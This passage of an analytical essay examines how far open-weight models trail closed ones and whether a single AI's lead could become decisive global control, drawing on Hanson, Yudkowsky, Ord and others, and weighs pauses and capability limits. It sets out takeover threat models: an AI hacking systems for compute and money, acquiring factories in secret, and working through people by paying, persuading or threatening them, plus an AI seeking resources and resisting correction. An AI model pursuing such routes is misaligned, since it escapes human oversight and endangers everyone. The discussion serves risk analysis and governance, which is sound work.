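The gap outsiders can measure best is between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on the Progress Index, a combined benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other comparisons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a comparison based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British government's estimate for cyber skills.

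| Measure | Date in 2026 | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | December | 93 days |
| Progress Index, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | December | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | January to May | 4 months |
| Length of task | September | 4.4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September | about 7 months |
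| Cyber skills, British government | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months |

These lags vary over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap.

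Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, times as long. The length for open models has been doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. However, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so these trends are no reason to expect the gap to close that soon.

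The gap between the leading companies is harder to measure in months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among public models in early December, according to Raschka. Any closed rival that scores above Kimi K3.1 Pro must be less than 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.2 by the same measure. On another index, the four highest-scoring models in September were all closed and the next four were all open. None of these gaps is nearly large enough for one company to outweigh all the others, because AI's abilities currently double over months, not weeks. If they doubled every week, the same gaps would be enormous.

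All these figures depend on release dates, but companies also have models they haven't released. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both companies are worried about their employer's most powerful internal models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many months ahead of the released models these are. If every leading company holds back its best model for the same length of time, the gaps between them don't change, but everyone else is further behind than the table shows.

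Holding a model back also removes one of the main ways leads shrink, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. A company might keep a dangerous model internal for good safety reasons and lengthen its lead as a result. If it then used the model to do AI research, it would be in much the same position as Hanson's AI team.

### From knowing more to controlling more

Hanson's description of the scenario ends when the AI knows more than everyone else. People who worry about what comes next use the term *decisive strategic advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as a state in which the leader can keep and strengthen its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

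Knowledge alone gives an AI the most power over things that computers control. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A far more capable AI could presumably break into many more systems and gain computing power and money from them. One of Hanson's readers suggested trading on financial markets, where the best AI might take most of the profits and spend them on more computers. Both methods have limits, because defenders repair flaws once they notice an attack, and a trader can win only what others are willing to stake.

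Weapons, robots and food still need factories, mines and farms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry rapidly builds more of itself, could shift power decisively to whoever grows fastest. That might be authoritarian countries, which can reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. But this growth takes time even for a very clever planner. If an AI controlled a thousandth of the world's industry and its share doubled every year, it would need ten years to control nearly all of it. If its share doubled every month, it would need ten months, and so many new factories would be hard to hide.

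*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, which it defines as the range of actions available to a system. In Hanson's scenario, the AI has vast intelligence and knowledge, but its control may still be small at the end of those few weeks. An AI without factories could work through people who have them, by paying, persuading or threatening them, or by serving a government. This might be the quickest way from knowledge to control, but others could refuse.

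The argument for a decisive advantage is that a wide enough lead could make existing defences obsolete. *The three main doctrines* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in an intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear weapons. It also suggests that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But the defence would have to be extremely reliable. If it stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 missiles, about ten would get through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

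*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any particular level of AI brings a decisive advantage. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a level at which the leader dominates everyone with weaker AI, even those just one level below. The paper argues that dominance may instead depend on being far enough ahead, and that rivals who can steal the leader's model may never fall that far behind. This fits the arithmetic above, since a lead of months matters only if capability is growing extremely fast, and theft can erase such a lead in a day.

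Rivals may also act before the leader is ready. In 2008 Hanson warned that anyone who declared a plan to build an AI to take over the world would seem to be committing an act of war, however benevolent they said the AI would be. An open attempt would therefore invite attack during the months when the AI still lacked factories and allies. A secret attempt would be safer for the AI, but it would have to acquire both without being discovered. A few weeks of superior learning might be enough to do terrible damage, but lasting control of the world would probably take longer or require a lot of human help.

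### Why such a lead would be dangerous

Hanson distinguished two dangers. The people who win a race might treat the losers badly, or the AI might turn against its creators. He thought the first was manageable because competing AI projects could buy shares in one another, much as players in the board game Imperial, who are bankers, can buy control of a hostile country instead of fighting it. When he asked which danger was the main concern, Yudkowsky said it was the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation." Shares in a rival project would offer little protection against an AI that doesn't respect property.

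If a single AI wins, its goals become extremely important. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that perhaps ten minds would decide almost everything, even with one to five companies each running up to three leading AIs in a million copies. Hanson's scenario has only one such mind. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI could be perfectly friendly if it had the right values, so the lead isn't harmful in itself, but nobody can reliably give an AI the right values.

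Several powerful AIs would not obviously be safer than one. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of having harmful goals, which is then the risk with a single winner. With five independent AIs, the chance that all are harmful is only 0.03 per cent, but the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 67 per cent. Several AIs are safer if the good ones can restrain the bad ones, and more dangerous if a single bad one can do irreversible damage. They would also probably share many faults, since developers train them in similar ways. Yudkowsky argued that a community of AIs trading improvements could leave people behind too, because human brains can't adopt those improvements.

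Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. A single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A lead of a few months would also mean a wider gap in ability, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

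Lack of time makes each of the other problems worse. Suppose a safety review takes two weeks. If the AI's capability doubles once a year, it is about 3 per cent more capable by the end of the review. If its capability doubles every week, it is four times as capable by then, and the reviewers have tested a version that no longer exists. Hanson asked why developers couldn't test an AI's values as it passed through roughly human levels, slowing down if necessary. Yudkowsky answered that good behaviour in those tests wouldn't guarantee good behaviour later, when the AI was much stronger and in different circumstances.

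Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen even if everyone stayed alive and prosperous. It is the more direct consequence of one AI outlearning and outmanoeuvring everyone else, because extinction requires further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole chain, and that an AI wouldn't have to be malevolent to cause either outcome. An AI with a harmless goal might still seek resources and resist correction because both would help it achieve that goal.

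Hanson still thought people were worrying too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he argued that we would know more about the problem later and that resources spent on it in the meantime had better uses. He had also proposed that AI developers show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems caused, which would give insurers a reason to demand tests. This is sensible advice if AI improves gradually and its failures are moderate, but it works badly in his own scenario, where the warning might last a few weeks and no insurer could pay the claim. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, whose author shares Yudkowsky's worries, also found Hanson's later arguments unpersuasive. The case for waiting depends on progress not being lumpy, and being wrong about that would be much worse than wasting some research.

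### What the scenario implies for pacing AI

Ord mentions several ways laws or companies might restrict recursive self-improvement: careful monitoring, keeping people in meaningful control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses at certain levels, and bans on particular methods. A limit on capability growth would have to be strict to keep a lead small. One doubling a month would still allow a 4,096-fold rise in a year, and a three-month lead would amount to a factor of eight in capability. With one doubling every six months, the annual rise would be fourfold and the same lead would amount to a factor of 1.4.

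The design of a pause matters as much as its length. Suppose every developer must stop for three months when its AI reaches some level. If each developer's pause starts when its own AI reaches that level, a company that gets there three months early also restarts three months early and keeps its lead. If everyone restarts on the same date, companies that were up to three months behind will have caught up. A common restart date would therefore do more to prevent a single winner, although it might make the race afterwards more intense. A pause that binds only the leader would also close the gap, but it could put a less careful company in front.

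Any such rule would be hard to apply in this scenario. A limit on monthly progress works only if someone can measure progress as it happens, and in the one-step version the AI may pass every threshold during one training run. Regulators would therefore have to judge a new design before anyone trained it at scale. They could monitor large data centres fairly easily, but they might never notice the project that mattered if Byrnes is right that a new algorithm could reach human ability on about ten chips in a couple of weeks. Pacing would work best if large insights led to large gains only with huge amounts of compute.

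Requiring companies to share their insights would shorten leads, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Semafor notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models, and the Firefox attacks came from a model that anyone can download. A compromise would be to share results with regulators and a few competitors but not with the public, though each additional recipient would give spies another place to steal them from.

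*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* proposes focusing more on what AI systems can know and do than on how intelligent they are. Limits on an AI's access to laboratories, money and the internet could slow its move from knowledge to control, even if its intelligence rose suddenly. These limits would have to be in place beforehand and withstand an AI that was better than their builders at finding security flaws.
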